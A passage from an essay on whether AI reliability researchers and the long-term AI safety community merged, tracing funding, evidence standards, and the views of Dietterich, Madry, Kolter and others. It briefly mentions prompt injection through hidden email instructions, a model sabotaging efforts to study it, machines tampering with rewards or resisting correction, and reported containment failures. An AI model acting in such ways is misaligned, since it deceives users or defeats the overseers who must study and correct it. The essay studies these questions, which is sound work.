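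Funding may have attracted work without changing researchers' views. If so, researchers should change topics after a grant but give the same reasons for their work, and some of that work should fade when the money ends. The eight reliability projects that FLI funded in 2015 fit the prediction about reasons, since none of their public summaries gave FLI's reasons for the work. Dietterich also remained critical of FLI's campaigning after taking its money.

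The evidence that grants influenced researchers' topics is weaker, because Dietterich and Platzer were already working on related problems. A grant also cannot explain the later signatures of Thomas and Sifakis, who were not among the 2015 winners. Money probably explains the timing of some projects better than it explains anyone's opinions.

**Standards of evidence.** Stix and Maas suggest that the two groups may differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate and which arguments they accept. They ask whether the failures of present systems are small-scale demonstrations of future problems with machines' goals, or whether that inference goes too far. Many engineers want a failure they can reproduce and test, while a philosopher may accept an argument that has no obvious flaw.

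If this account is right, engineers should worry more after a demonstration than after a better argument. Etzioni's demand for data fits, as does Dietterich's 2024 proposal that funders pay for a careful assessment of each risk. The extinction statement fits less well. Reliability researchers who signed it in May 2023 had much better evidence about the arrival of capable AI than about loss of control. Language models had shown that AI was becoming more capable, but the containment failures at Anthropic and OpenAI were still three years away.

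Waiting for a demonstration is also risky. Dafoe and Russell recalled that in September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong, though it doesn't show that every predicted technology arrives. But if the first clear demonstration of a danger might itself be catastrophic, researchers can't insist on seeing it before they start work.

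Some sceptics may have slowly become more worried. If so, we would expect some of them to sign later warnings, and three members of the sceptical 2008–09 AAAI panel, Horvitz, Selman and McAllester, did sign the extinction statement. But Horvitz and McAllester had publicly taken such dangers seriously by 2015, so they may have held these opinions for years before signing.

These explanations can all be true of the same researcher, who could begin by agreeing on tasks, accept a grant to extend the work and grow more worried when better evidence appeared. The best evidence of a change of mind is dated statements from the same person about the same danger, and those are rare.

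### Aleksander Madry and Zico Kolter

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University made one such statement. He and Aleksander Madry of MIT became known for research on making neural networks withstand adversarial examples. Both later took safety posts at OpenAI, where they had to explain publicly which dangers they were guarding against.

Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to measure and forecast catastrophic risks. The team began with four: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. That December, he told a US Senate forum that he wanted to take the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements" (Mądry 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). In a talk to safety researchers the same month, he said his concern was "not only existential risks" but anything catastrophic (Madry 2023, *Preparedness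 @ OpenAI*). He said elaborate scenarios helped his team think of dangers, but it then had to establish whether each danger was real yet, and he found little science on the subject.

He applied his standard of evidence to reassurance as well. He thought a team needed a very good basis for declaring a danger not yet real, and could not just assume the danger was remote until somebody proved otherwise.

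Madry also asked his team to look for "unknown unknowns", the phrase at the centre of Dietterich's presidential address. Dietterich used it to mean gaps in an AI system's model of the world, while Madry used it to mean kinds of catastrophe that OpenAI had not thought to track. The phrase may have helped researchers in the two traditions talk to each other, but it could also make the traditions seem closer than they were.

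OpenAI later took Madry off the safety post, as The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported, and moved him to work on AI reasoning. He resigned in May 2026, planning to study AI's economic effects, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. In October he returned to work with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) linked his return to growing concern about AI's advance, but the newspaper's description doesn't establish Madry's own reason.

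Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and leads the committee that can delay a release it considers unsafe. In February 2025 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris questioned him in front of an audience, and Kolter described three dangers in the order he expected them to become serious (Kolter 2025, *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*). First, outsiders can already trick AI systems into harming their users, for example by hiding instructions in an email. Second, malicious users may get help from AI with weapons or cyberattacks. Third, people may lose control of the AI.

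He said loss of control had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was "becoming much more tangible". He admitted he might be late to this view, and that his own academic research dealt mostly with the other two dangers. He wanted people to work on all three immediately, because the later ones could do far more damage. He thought solving the earlier ones would help with control but would not be enough.

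Kolter's account is the best direct evidence of a change of mind in this group, and it also fits the explanation about standards of evidence. He said he had once considered some research on loss of control speculative and no longer did. But he added that judgements about how far such research lowers the risk were "all just vibes", and he wanted better ways to measure that effect.

Shlegeris raised a difficulty with that, which was that a model might sabotage attempts to study it and researchers might have only one chance to get some things right. Kolter did not claim to have an answer. He was very uncertain about how events would unfold, and he worried most that experts would become attached to one picture of the world and fail to notice when the world changed.

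Some of what he described has since changed. He argued that companies mostly did not want to give AI systems full autonomy and would put guardrails around what agents could do, a position close to Dietterich's in 2015. He also thought that systems used only inside companies would not be the main near-term concern. Nineteen months later, an unreleased research model led OpenAI to pause training.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that Kolter listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and the effects of chatbots on mental health when he described his job to the Associated Press. He did not make loss of control his main subject, saying, "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here." He also said that very few people in machine learning had foreseen the "explosion of capabilities".

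Two people are too few to show how working at a company affects a researcher's opinions. They and OpenAI chose each other, and both researchers took their jobs after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations of AI. Their jobs also gave them reasons to sound serious about catastrophe and reassuring about the company. Still, they show that a robustness researcher can accept responsibility for extreme risks while still giving ordinary harms a lot of weight.

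### Did scholars find one field?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues give the clearest scholarly account of a merger, though not one between reliability research and long-term AI safety. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have combined into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A typical recruit in their account is a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums and then takes a job at an AI company.

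Dietterich, Platzer and Sifakis did not enter the subject that way. Ahmed and colleagues say they do not examine parallel communities in depth. So their study is good evidence that long-term AI safety became a coherent community, but not that reliability researchers joined it. They note, though, that academic groups began to attract donations from the same sources.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a nearly opposite picture of AI safety by starting from published papers. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. From 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 that gave a clear need for safe AI as their motivation and were useful beyond a single application.

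Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark is one of its representative works. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. Only some papers in that group discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, like that for aircraft and medicines. They think treating it mainly as work on extinction may exclude researchers, mislead the public and make people who doubt the danger resist safety measures.

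Their search partly determined this result. It can pick up a paper on noisy data because the paper uses the word "robust", even if its author has never thought of joining a field called AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases leave out forums such as LessWrong and most unreviewed papers, where people worried about superintelligence publish much of their work. Ahmed and colleagues started from those people's institutions and found a community built around extinction risk. Both findings are consistent with two groups that overlap only in part.

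The review contains some evidence of convergence. Early papers on training safer agents mainly addressed technical problems in reinforcement learning, but more recent ones are explicitly about matching a machine's rewards to human goals. The number of safety papers also grew from 2016 onward. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of that growth to the spread of deep learning, which would have made reliability more urgent even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

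Burden and colleagues describe the history as a progression from speculation to an academic discipline, and tell it mainly through Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yet in 2023 they estimated that only hundreds of people worked on AI existential safety. They almost certainly did not count everyone who worked on robustness, verification and safe reinforcement learning, since that would have produced a larger number.

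Reliability research and AI safety also remained institutionally distant. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual system outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Forlini (2026) reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* that in September 2026 an OpenAI safety researcher still saw a wide divide between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity experts. Cybersecurity and reliability research are different fields, but both draw on long experience of making systems withstand conditions their designers did not expect.

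### What a few dissenters can refute

The cases of Dietterich, Littman and Sifakis alone can't show that the merger failed. Every field contains people who disagree about its purpose, and these three are easy to study partly because they argued in public. Their opinions are enough to refute a claim about all reliability researchers, but a claim about most of them depends on how many share those opinions, which a few well-documented cases can't establish.

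The eight FLI grants are better evidence on that point, because they were selected by research subject and not by anyone's opinions. If 31 per cent of such researchers would have given one of the long-term reasons in a public summary, the chance that none of the eight would do so is about 5 per cent. The true share could therefore have been nearly a third, but a majority is very unlikely. Applicants to a fund with a stated concern about the end of humanity were, if anything, more likely than their colleagues to give those reasons. The calculation applies only to what they said in public in 2015.

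The dissenters also matter because organisers and journalists used prominent names, including Dietterich's, to show that mainstream AI had accepted the concern. Anyone who cites his signature as evidence of this should also consider his explanation.

A defender of the merger claim could answer that researchers' reasons are irrelevant, since doctors who study the same disease belong to one field whatever their motives. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. By that definition, Dietterich and Platzer belonged to the field before FLI existed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the definition appealing but at odds with how AI safety researchers and organisations often talk about their work.

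The comparison with medicine holds as long as different motives lead to the same research. They often did, which is why Dietterich and Jessica Taylor of MIRI could organise a workshop together. But a researcher who expects a detector to face only unfamiliar objects can stop once it catches enough of them, while one who expects a machine to evade the detector must also test it against a system that is trying to evade it.
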